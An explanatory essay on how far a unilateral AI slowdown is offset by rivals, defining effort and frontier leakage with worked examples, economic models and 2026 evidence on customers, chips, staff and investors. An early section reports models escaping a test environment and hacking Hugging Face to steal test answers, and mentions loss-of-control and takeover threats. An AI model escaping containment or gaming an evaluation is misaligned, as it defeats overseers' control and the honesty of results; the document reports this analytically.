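# Estimating how far a unilateral AI slowdown shifts development to other actors

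## What it means for a slowdown to shift AI development elsewhere

In a unilateral AI slowdown, one company or country deliberately slows its AI development without a matching commitment from its rivals. A pause is a slowdown that stops development entirely. People who favour slowing usually want the whole world to reach dangerous capabilities later, and one developer cannot achieve that alone if others make up the difference. The practical question is therefore how much the world slows down if the leading company or country does.

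The leakage rate is the share of a slowdown that other actors offset. At 0%, global AI development slows by as much as the slowing actor did. At 100%, it continues at its previous pace, and the slowing actor has lost some of its relative position without causing any delay. Nobody has measured the leakage rate in AI, although many policy arguments treat it as known.

### How developers advance and how rivals follow

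The AI models at issue are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer first runs the model over huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This stage has become expensive.

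Developers need algorithms, data and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, singles out compute as the input that governments can durably control. A data centre is harder to move to another country than a training method, which someone who knows it can take with them.

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. A leader's raw lead over a follower, which is also the follower's lag, is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. This measures past progress. The time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped today could be longer or shorter, because a follower does not progress in the same way as the developer that went first.

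Part of a follower's progress comes from its own research and would happen even with nothing to copy. The rest is diffusion, which is what the follower gains from the leader's published work, released models, departing staff or stolen secrets. Arguments about China often raise one form of diffusion called distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. IFP describes this as a free ride on the costly reinforcement learning that the stronger model's maker paid for. A model much smaller than the one it learns from gains less from distillation, so a developer short of compute also benefits less. Theft of the stronger model's weights would be far worse for the leader, because a thief with enough chips could run the model itself. IFP judges that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights.

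A slowdown by the leader can also mean several things. Under IFP's proposal, developers whose automated AI research crossed a danger threshold would keep their chips running but move them, along with staff, from that research to safety research or serving customers. A company might instead keep improving its models internally and release them later. That would leave rivals who copy its models without new ones to copy for a while, but it would barely slow the company's own research, so it could affect rivals quite differently from a cut in research.

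### Catastrophes that more time could help prevent

The harms that motivate calls for a slowdown are large and hard to reverse. Of these, laboratory staff talk most about loss of control. It starts with misalignment, where a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, and becomes a catastrophe if the system is too capable for anyone to stop.

A small example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The economic damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm of agents,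 equally misaligned, might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Misuse is a separate danger, in which a model follows the instructions of a user who wants to launch a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. IFP worries most about fields where attacks can advance faster than defences, such as when an engineered virus could spread before anyone had a countermeasure. It also lists concentration of power, which could follow if one company kept for itself models far stronger than any available to the public.

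The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that extra time would help because, at each stage of development, people have to make sure that the systems they build at the next stage will not destroy humanity. That work takes time even if AI does most of it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, would shorten the stages. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because that year's models were too weak to show the failures worth studying. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a month's delay depends on when it happens. Delay also postpones new medicines and economic growth.

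Who develops the AI also matters. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. On that view, moving work from a careful developer to a careless one can leave the world worse off even if the total amount of work falls.

### Where the idea of leakage comes from

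The term "leakage" comes from climate policy. Suppose one country taxes carbon and its neighbours do not. Its steelmakers' costs rise, so foreign steel becomes the better buy. If customers want as much steel as before, some production and its emissions move abroad. Economists call this carbon leakage and calculate it as the rise in emissions outside the countries that acted, divided by the cut inside them. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and others emit 20 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 20%.

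The rate can exceed 100%, for instance when production moves to much dirtier plants. It can also be negative if a strict policy makes clean technology cheaper and other countries adopt it without any policy of their own.

Much of this carries over to AI. If a company stops improving its models, some customers will go to a competitor, and investment and engineers may follow. But AI differs from carbon emissions in two ways that affect the estimate. First, the harm from a unit of AI progress depends on who makes it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Second, every extra tonne of emissions counts, but extra AI work may not. If the danger begins when anyone first builds a system of a certain power, what matters is the date that happens, and extra work by a developer far behind may not change that date. One can therefore measure leakage in effort or in dates,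 and the two measures can give very different results.

The other big difference from carbon leakage is that some AI developers progress partly by copying a leader's models. That part of their progress depends on the leader to keep going, whereas a foreign steel mill can make steel even if the domestic one shuts down. Negative leakage is therefore a more serious possibility in AI than readers familiar with climate economics might expect.

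### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Proposals to pause AI go back at least to 2023, but in 2026 they began coming from the leading labs themselves. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces this change. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

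A week after that, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet call for a slowdown. The signatories' reason was that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, noted that a little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic and that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

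On 12 September, Amodei of Anthropic called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Amodei committed Anthropic to take only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He left limits on the pace of development to coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. OpenAI had come closer to a unilateral slowdown in August, when it said it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns.

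Governments were not persuaded to slow AI development. Donald Trump treated the matter as part of the competition with China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), and Beijing also rejected the idea (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). With coordination so far off, acting alone became a serious option, despite the old objection that whoever slows first gives the lead to someone less careful. Nolan reported that experts gave this objection as the reason the laboratories wanted government help.

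Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The comparison captures the pressure on a chief executive well enough, but it is less useful for deciding whether a slowdown would work, because the game gives each player only two moves and fixes the payoffs in advance. A real rival can respond a little or a lot, and people disagree about how much it would.

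### What a rival can do

When the leader slows, a rival can speed up, carry on as before or slow down.

A rival speeds up if it puts more resources into AI development than it would have without the slowdown, rather than carrying on with its existing plans. For example, it might buy more chips because it now thinks it can take the lead, or hire researchers who have less to do at the company that slowed down.

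People often mistake a follower catching up for a follower speeding up, because the leader sees the gap close in both cases. Suppose a follower needs one year to reach the leader's current level. If the leader stops for six months and the follower keeps its old pace, the follower ends up six months behind but has offset none of the delay. The leader is still ahead, and every later capability reaches the world six months later than it would have. If the leader instead stops for two years, the follower draws level after one year at its old pace and then moves ahead. The world's delay stops growing at that point, so during the second year the leader loses its position without delaying development any further. If the follower had sped up, it would have drawn level sooner.

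In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not distinguish between China continuing AI development and China pulling ahead. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, in remarks quoted by Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and he went on to warn of what would follow if China pulled ahead. But China could continue without pulling ahead. Whether it pulled ahead would depend on how long the American pause lasted, how big the US lead was at the start, and how much of China's pace depends on American models. His remark doesn't settle any of these questions, though he may still be right about a long pause.

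Discussions of a slowdown often leave out the possibility that the rival slows down too. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, raises it by describing an apparent tension in the American debate, where the same people sometimes claim both that Chinese laboratories advance by copying American models and that China would take over if America slowed. If the copying claim is largely true, a developer racing to keep up may be unable to take the lead, and slowing American models alone might slow much of the world without a treaty. *America First* calls this speculation, admits that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and grants that Chinese laboratories have pioneered techniques that American ones now use. The hypothesis is worth testing, but it is not yet a sound basis for national policy.

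Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and if a leader speeds up the others, a slower leader should speed them up less. In the same essay, he rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. These two positions are compatible only if those states could build it largely through their own research.

A rival might also slow down for reasons other than copying. Singer expects that China's position may well change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

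Anyone estimating the leakage rate has to specify who is slowing down, in what way, and for how long. They then have to give a range for the rate, separate measurements from guesses, and check whether the case for acting alone holds across that range. Governments and the boards of AI companies need this estimate because they might have to slow down first. A board will worry about competitors at home and abroad, while a government can bind its own companies but not foreign ones.

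## Choosing a definition of the leakage rate

The same pause can have a high leakage rate measured in dates and a negative one measured in effort, so an estimate has to begin with definitions. Effort leakage divides the extra research that rivals do because of a slowdown by the research that the slowing actor gives up:

Effort leakage = increase in rivals' effort ÷ decrease in the slowing actor's effort

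Frontier leakage counts dates. It is the share of the slowing actor's own delay that fails to delay the world:

Frontier leakage = 1 − (delay in the world's first arrival ÷ delay in the slowing actor's own arrival)

The world's first arrival is the date when the first developer reaches a chosen capability, such as AI that can do all of an AI company's software engineering.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader would reach a milestone at month 12 but pauses for 12 months, starting now, and reaches it at month 24 instead. A follower would reach it at month 18 whether or not the leader pauses. The leader's 12-month pause therefore delays the world's first arrival by only 6 months, from month 12 to month 18, so frontier leakage is 1 − 6/12, or 50%. Effort leakage is zero because the follower did not speed up.

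The follower might instead speed up, perhaps because its investors now think it can win, and arrive at month 16. The world then gains only 4 months, and frontier leakage rises to 67%. Or the follower might have less to copy while the leader stands still, and arrive at month 22. The world gains 10 months, and frontier leakage falls to 17%.

Effort leakage can be calculated for these cases if we assume that both developers normally progress at the same steady rate, so that the leader has 12 months' worth of work left and the follower has 18. A follower that finishes in 16 months is working 12.5% faster. It does an extra 1.5 months' worth of work over the leader's 12 idle months, so effort leakage is 1.5/12, or 12.5%. A follower that needs 22 months is working 18% slower, so effort leakage is −18%.

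| What the follower does | Follower arrives | World's delay | Frontier leakage | Effort leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | Month 16 | 4 months | 67% | 12.5% |
| Carries on as before | Month 18 | 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| Slows, with less to copy | Month 22 | 10 months | 17% | −18% |

Frontier leakage here has two parts. The follower's existing pace contributes 50 percentage points in every row, because it was going to arrive at month 18 anyway. This part depends on how far behind the follower was and how long the pause lasts. The follower's response to the pause adds 17 points if it speeds up and subtracts 33 if it slows down. Whether China would "race" affects only this second part.

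Frontier leakage also cannot be negative when the leader is the one slowing down. However much the follower slows, the leader still arrives at month 24, so the world's delay never exceeds the leader's. Effort leakage can be negative if a rival slows down too.

### Which danger each measure fits

Effort leakage is the right measure if risk depends on total activity, as it would if every large training run had its own chance of producing a system that escapes control, no matter who ran it. Frontier leakage is the right measure if risk depends on the most capable system in existence.

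Economists have built models on both assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes the threshold, and the hazard depends on how far past it that firm is, regardless of the other firm's capability. Holding the frontier back while the threshold rises reduces the risk, so the quantity to measure is how long the world's frontier is delayed.

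Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead adds up the danger from every laboratory, since a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. The model follows three equal laboratories from the point where AI automates their software engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. In one run, a single laboratory cuts the share of its compute used for capability research from 50% to 0.06%, and its two rivals respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%.

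The restrained laboratory's share falls by 50 percentage points and its rivals' shares fall by a combined 30, so effort leakage is about −60%. The restrained laboratory finishes 51 months late, but the earliest finish by any laboratory slips by only 2 months, so frontier leakage is about 96%.

This restraint lowers the model's probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, because one source of danger has slowed almost to a stop and the other two have slowed somewhat. The dates alone understate this benefit, making the restraint look almost worthless. The effort figure overstates it. A rate of −60% suggests that one laboratory could achieve nearly the full reduction alone, but a rule that held all three to the same 0.06% would lower the probability to 6%. None of these numbers is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting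 group AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example.

First-arrival dates also leave out what happens afterwards. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower under two assumptions about when the danger ends. Under the first, it ends everywhere when one country finishes development, for instance because that country can then defend everyone else. A 12-month pause by the leader, with the freed compute going to safety research, then cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. Under the second, each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, and the same pause cuts the probability only from 99% to 94%. Frontier leakage is a good guide to risk only under the first, optimistic assumption.

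For loss of control, the date when anyone first builds a sufficiently powerful system still seems the better default. The case for using that date is weaker for misuse, because someone designing a virus can choose whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards, so the second and third developers to build one also matter. A policy estimate should give both rates, before any weighting for how careful each developer is.

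### What the rival would have done anyway

Both formulas compare the future with a slowdown to the future without one, and only one of these happens. Comparing a rival's pace before and after the slowdown instead would be badly misleading in AI, because everyone's compute is growing. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that never changes its plans still doubles its research capacity every year. An observer who saw the follower working twice as fast a year into the leader's pause might call that a reaction to the pause, even though it would have happened anyway.

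Frontier leakage, the total, is easier to estimate than effort leakage, the part due to the follower's response, because its formula does not include the date the follower would have arrived without the pause. Suppose an analyst believes that date is month 20, when it is actually month 18. If the follower arrives in month 18, the analyst will mistake this for a two-month acceleration and overstate effort leakage, but will still correctly calculate frontier leakage as 50%.

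An error in estimating when the leader would have arrived without the pause makes both leakage rates wrong. If an accident would have held the leader up until month 15 anyway, a pause that moves its arrival to month 24 delays it by only 9 months. If the pause delays the world's first arrival by 3 months, frontier leakage is 1 − 3/9, or 67%.

Theft complicates the comparison further. AI Futures Project points out that if the leader races ahead, China could steal the same capabilities almost at once. In the example, the follower's undisturbed date might then be month 13, just after the leader's. If the leader pauses and the follower, with nothing to steal, arrives at month 18 instead, the pause has slowed the follower by five months, although outsiders may think the follower simply carried on.

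The most common mistake in public argument is to treat a rival's existing pace as a response to the slowdown, or as enough to cancel it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, says that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest continue. But in the worked example the follower continues too, and the world gets an extra six months. The claim would hold for first-arrival dates if the other companies were level with the one that paused, because the date would not move. The top laboratories may well be nearly level, but that needs its own evidence. If risk follows total activity, the claim is false even when the companies are level, because one dangerous programme has stopped.

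Amodei made a similar slip in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He called it "absolutely correct" to argue that if America slows down, "China will just jump ahead and beat us". He then imagined a two-year American lead and suggested spending six months of it on safety. If China kept its existing pace, it would still be 18 months behind afterwards, and frontier leakage would be zero. It is sounder to treat the lead as time that can be used, as he did in the second half of his answer.

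### Whether a company or a country slows down

The worked example has only one follower, but a company usually has closer rivals at home than abroad. We can add a domestic competitor that would reach the milestone at month 13. If the leading company pauses alone for 12 months, the competitor gets there first and the milestone is delayed by only one month, so frontier leakage is 92%. If the government pauses both companies for the same 12 months, the foreign follower gets there first, at month 18, and frontier leakage is 50%. Only the domestic competitor behaves differently between the two cases, because the government's rule requires it to pause.

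Effort leakage also depends on whether one company or the whole country pauses. If one company pauses, engineers who leave it for domestic competitors count as leakage. Under a national pause, they have no active laboratory to join at home, so only those who go abroad count. A high rate for one company therefore isn't evidence that a national slowdown would leak as much.

### Which milestone, and how much time the leader recovers

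At month 15 in the worked example, nobody has reached the milestone, the world is three months late, and measured leakage is zero. Leakage appears only at month 18. An estimate therefore has to specify a milestone and cover enough time for the follower to reach it.

The choice of milestone matters even more if the leader keeps adding chips during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a laboratory can recover part of the lost time if it resumes work with more compute than it had when it stopped. In that scenario, a 12-month pause at the start delays the next milestone by the full 12 months, but it delays the final milestone, which is 18 months away at full speed, by only about 5 months.

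The same reasoning changes the worked example. If the leader's research capacity doubles every year, the research it has accumulated after t months can be measured as 2^(t/12) − 1. Without a pause, it reaches the milestone at month 12, so the milestone requires 2 − 1 = 1 unit. After a 12-month pause, it starts with double the capacity and has accumulated 2^(t/12) − 2 by month t. This reaches 1 when 2^(t/12) = 3, at month 19. The leader's own delay is now 7 months instead of 12. The follower still arrives at month 18, so the world still reaches the milestone 6 months later than without the pause, but frontier leakage drops from 50% to about 15%.

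The leakage rate fell between the two versions because the leader gave up less. This is better for the leader, but the world's delay is the same in both. It is therefore safer to state the world's delay in months next to any percentage, and to say whether the percentage is a share of the pause or of the delay the pause causes.

It is uncertain whether a leader would recover the lost time. Gan assumes that compute grows regardless of what the laboratory does, but investors might be less willing to pay for new data centres at a company that had stopped improving its models. Recovery would also carry a risk, because the leader would pass through the later, more hazardous stages faster. AI Futures Project worries that compute left unused during an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement broke down.

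Frontier leakage from a long pause can be high at one milestone and low at another. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower catches up 12 months after the leader stops. If the leader stays stopped for 36 months, the next small step in capability reaches the world about 12 months late instead of 36, so leakage is 67%. But once the follower has caught up, it has nobody to copy and advances slowly. The leader restarts with far more compute and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6 instead of month 18, so leakage at that milestone is zero. Which figure matters depends on whether a rival could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

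### Spending is not progress

Analysts often measure effort in money or chips because these are easier to observe than progress. But research speed rises less than proportionally with spending. Gan assumes a research elasticity of 0.5, meaning that 1% more compute makes research about 0.5% faster. On that assumption, a laboratory that halves its research compute finishes at month 22.1 instead of month 18. The 50% cut lengthens development by less than a quarter, partly because of the elasticity and partly because compute keeps growing.

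The effort leakage of −60% in Gan's three-laboratory run was a ratio of compute shares. Measured by research speed, it is about −34%, because the rivals' 30% cut in compute slows each of them by only 16%, while the restrained laboratory slows by about 97%. Both figures are correct for what they measure, but a ratio that mixed units, such as a rival's extra spending divided by a leader's lost progress, would be meaningless.

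Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, estimates that real safety laws would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which would cut a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8 times. It equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If equal ratios of compute take equal time to close, the laws would shorten that lead by three to six days. Taking 2% off the lead itself would give a loss of one to two weeks.

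The post puts the direct cost of safety testing at about 0.1% of the cost of training, but people at AI laboratories told its author that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% overall. Neither figure captures all of the delay, because a test can hold up a model for a month however little the testers charge.

### Why one rate cannot cover every pause

Giving leakage as a single percentage can lead people to assume that the delay is proportional to the length of the pause. In the worked example, the follower is six months behind. As long as it keeps its pace, a two-month pause delays the world by two months and a four-year pause delays it by six months. Applying a leakage rate of 50% to both pauses would wrongly give delays of one month and two years.

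| Length of pause | World's delay | Frontier leakage over the whole pause | Leakage on one more month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 50% | 100% |
| 24 months | 6 months | 75% | 100% |
| 48 months | 6 months | 87.5% | 100% |

This table doesn't count any time the leader recovers after the pause. Each additional month of pause has 0% leakage until the follower catches up, and 100% after that. The 50% figure for a 12-month pause is an average of these two rates, so no single month has 50% leakage.

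A limit in months is more useful. AI Futures Project gives one, estimating that American pacing alone could gain "at most a year or so". That is longer than the four to eight months it estimates for the American lead, because it expects China to progress more slowly when it has less to copy. If that estimate is right, a 12-month pause would have a frontier leakage of about zero, compared with 50% for a follower that starts six months behind and never slows. The difference comes entirely from how long the follower takes to catch up, so an accurate measurement of the lead would not be enough to determine the leakage.

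The jump to 100% is not inevitable either, because a follower that draws level may decide to stop. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader pauses while the follower works at full speed until it catches up, and then both hold back until safety catches up too. Frontier leakage stays at zero in this case because the follower never moves the frontier while the leader waits.

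## Estimating leakage when one company slows down

When a single company slows down, its domestic rivals can quickly take over what it gives up, because they sell to the same customers, rent chips from the same suppliers and hire from the same pool of researchers. This can happen in four ways: customers switch, chips change hands, staff leave and investors move their money. For each, analysts need to estimate how much moves and how much it speeds up rivals' research. They can often measure the amount that moves, but they mostly have to guess its effect on research.

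### Customers who switch

The diversion ratio is the share of a company's lost customers that a given rival gains. Competition authorities use it to judge mergers. If a company loses 100 customers and 50 of them go to OpenAI, the diversion ratio to OpenAI is 50%. Revenue is a better basis for estimating leakage than customer numbers, because revenue pays for research.

Suppose three equally advanced laboratories each spend 100 on research compute. One stops its research and loses 150 of revenue. The other two gain 80% of that revenue, or 60 each, and the rest goes to smaller developers or leaves the market. Each rival puts half of its gain into research compute, so its spending rises from 100 to 130. Together the rivals have added 60 and the first laboratory has cut 100, so effort leakage is 60%.

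If the research elasticity is one half, 30% more compute makes each rival's research about 14% faster, because the square root of 1.3 is about 1.14. Effort leakage measured in research speed is therefore only 28%.

The frontier still speeds up, and a milestone that was 12 months away now arrives after about 10.5 months. If the first laboratory pauses for 12 months, frontier leakage is about 112%. It would have been 100% even if the rivals had gained nothing, because they were already level with the first laboratory. Yet the combined research speed of the three laboratories falls by 24%, so the pause does some good if the aim is to reduce total activity, though it does harm if the aim is to delay the date when any laboratory first reaches the milestone.

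The result depends heavily on how much revenue the laboratory loses and how much of it the rivals reinvest.

| Assumption | Each rival's research compute | Effort leakage, in compute | Gain in each rival's research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 130 | 60% | 14% |
| The laboratory loses 30 of revenue, not 150 | 106 | 12% | 3% |
| Rivals reinvest 20% of their gain, not 50% | 112 | 24% | 6% |

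About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But a company that stops research can still sell its existing models, and many customers don't buy the best one. A month after Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5, went back on sale in July, it made up only 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending (Ramp Economics Lab, *Cracks in the AI thesis*).

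That tolerance has limits. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slower growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. A laboratory that stopped improving its models would probably keep most of its business for some months, but not for years.

Anthropic's accounts also give a rough check on the reinvestment rate. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 55% of its $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion, on compute and infrastructure. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would leave roughly 40% of revenue for research and other uses. This breakdown is shaky, because Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, more than the total compute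 and infrastructure spending implied by Zinner's percentage.

The 40% figure is an average, but leakage depends on what a rival does with an extra dollar. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A company with that much cash can buy more chips without first winning a competitor's customers. If Anthropic's rivals are equally well funded, the true reinvestment rate could be far below one half.

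Diversion ratios are hard to get from public data. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that in April 2026, among businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management company, the share paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 points while the share paying OpenAI fell by 2.9. These figures don't show whether OpenAI's lost customers went to Anthropic, and many businesses pay both. Among the heavy AI users who buy through platforms offering many models, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% also paid OpenAI in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Such a business can move half its work from one company to the other without cancelling anything, and the adoption figures will not change. To estimate diversion, an analyst would need each customer's weekly spending with each developer.

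### Chips that change hands

Extra revenue speeds up a rival's research only if the rival can turn it into computing power, so counting the money and the chips separately would count the same gain twice. The size of that gain depends on how many chips the slowing company gives up, how many of those reach another frontier developer, and what share that developer uses for research.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. The table gives estimates from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. The table measures compute as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

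| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented from cloud companies |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Mostly rented, largely from Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google |
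| Meta's AI laboratory | Part of Meta's 2.3 million, plus some rented | Mostly Meta |

If Google DeepMind stopped its research, Google would decide whether anyone else got the chips. If Anthropic stopped, it would have good reason to keep its chips and use them for safety research or serving customers. Its contracts commit it to paying Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

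Other arrangements are less binding. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of capacity that is conditional or that one side can terminate. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, under agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A long pause would therefore release more chips than a short one.

AI companies already rent chips to rivals. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone held nearly half of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. xAI hadn't paused development, but a company that did could rent out its chips in the same way.

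In the three-laboratory example, the two rivals want an extra 60 of compute. If the first laboratory returns its rented chips, 100 of compute comes onto the market, and the rivals can easily get the 60 they want. If it keeps the chips, the rivals have to outbid other users. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight. Another rise of that size, on everything the rivals rent, would cancel their gain, because spending 130 would buy only what 100 did before.

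A laboratory that stops its research but keeps its chips should therefore cause much less leakage than one that gives them up. Keeping the chips would limit leakage less over time, however. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table used less than half of the world's AI compute, so over a year or two the rivals could outbid other users for chips.

### Staff and investors

Staff leakage is the number of people, above the normal rate, who leave to join capability research at a rival. Converting that number into research speed is difficult. A rival with a fixed number of chips gains less from each extra researcher, because they all share the chips for experiments. But a researcher can also bring methods the rival didn't know, which would give it a one-off jump rather than a permanently faster pace.

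A pause could even keep people from leaving. OpenAI lost several prominent safety staff in 2026, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. When it paused some of its work that summer, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. This is one person's judgment, but it is a reason not to assume that a company that slows down always loses staff.

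Leakage through investors depends on the new money companies raise. When a shareholder sells Anthropic stock, the cash comes from the buyer, so the sale doesn't change how much cash Anthropic has. The seller may put the proceeds into a rival, but the buyer now has less to invest elsewhere. Leakage occurs if the slowdown lets a rival raise more money than it otherwise would, or raise it more cheaply, and the rival spends that money on research.

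*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic, supply its chips, buy its models and build competing ones. If Anthropic slowed, Google could spend more on its own laboratory without any investor moving money between companies. But if a leading company stopped because its models were dangerous, that might frighten investors away from the whole industry, making leakage through investment negative.

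### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone to comply, but its other models stayed on sale, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

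In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points to 42.4% in June, while OpenAI's slipped by 0.1 to 39.5%, so there was no rush of businesses away from Anthropic. Spending may have moved more than subscriptions. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which uses a different set of card transactions, reports that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI was presumably ahead in June. According to 赵's *AI商业模式遭冲击*, a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*, the withdrawal also clearly hurt Anthropic's revenue growth that month.

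The damage did not last. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch kept its median forecast of Anthropic's revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion even while the ban was in force. Its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) explains that Anthropic's fast-growing coding product ran on models the order did not cover.

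A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much development this could have shifted. If Fable would have brought in 11.4% of revenue, 18 days without it cost Anthropic about $370 million at July's rate. Suppose all of that went to OpenAI, and OpenAI spent half of it on research compute. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if only half of that $50 billion was for research, the extra money would raise OpenAI's research compute by about 0.7% and its research speed by about 0.4% for one year, which is too small a change for anyone to detect from outside.

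The episode is also a poor stand-in for a pause by one company, because the government also made Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported. Customers who might have switched therefore had less to switch to. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, too short a time for many businesses to have come to depend on it.

At best, the withdrawal can show how customers behave when a company loses its newest product for less than three weeks and keeps the rest. It cannot give a leakage rate, because Anthropic did not stop its research. Some of its foreign staff may have worked more slowly without the two models, but the company probably gave up almost no research, and dividing by an amount close to zero would give a meaningless rate. A business that switched its programming work to OpenAI in June moved revenue there, but it shifted development only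 if OpenAI then did research that it would not otherwise have done.

### OpenAI's partial pause

The delay to OpenAI's Astra model in August is closer to a unilateral slowdown, because OpenAI chose to slow part of its development when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in its own safety framework. Axios reported only that OpenAI had paused some of its work. Without knowing how much research compute that involved, or whether OpenAI used it for something else, nobody can calculate what share of the slowdown its rivals offset.

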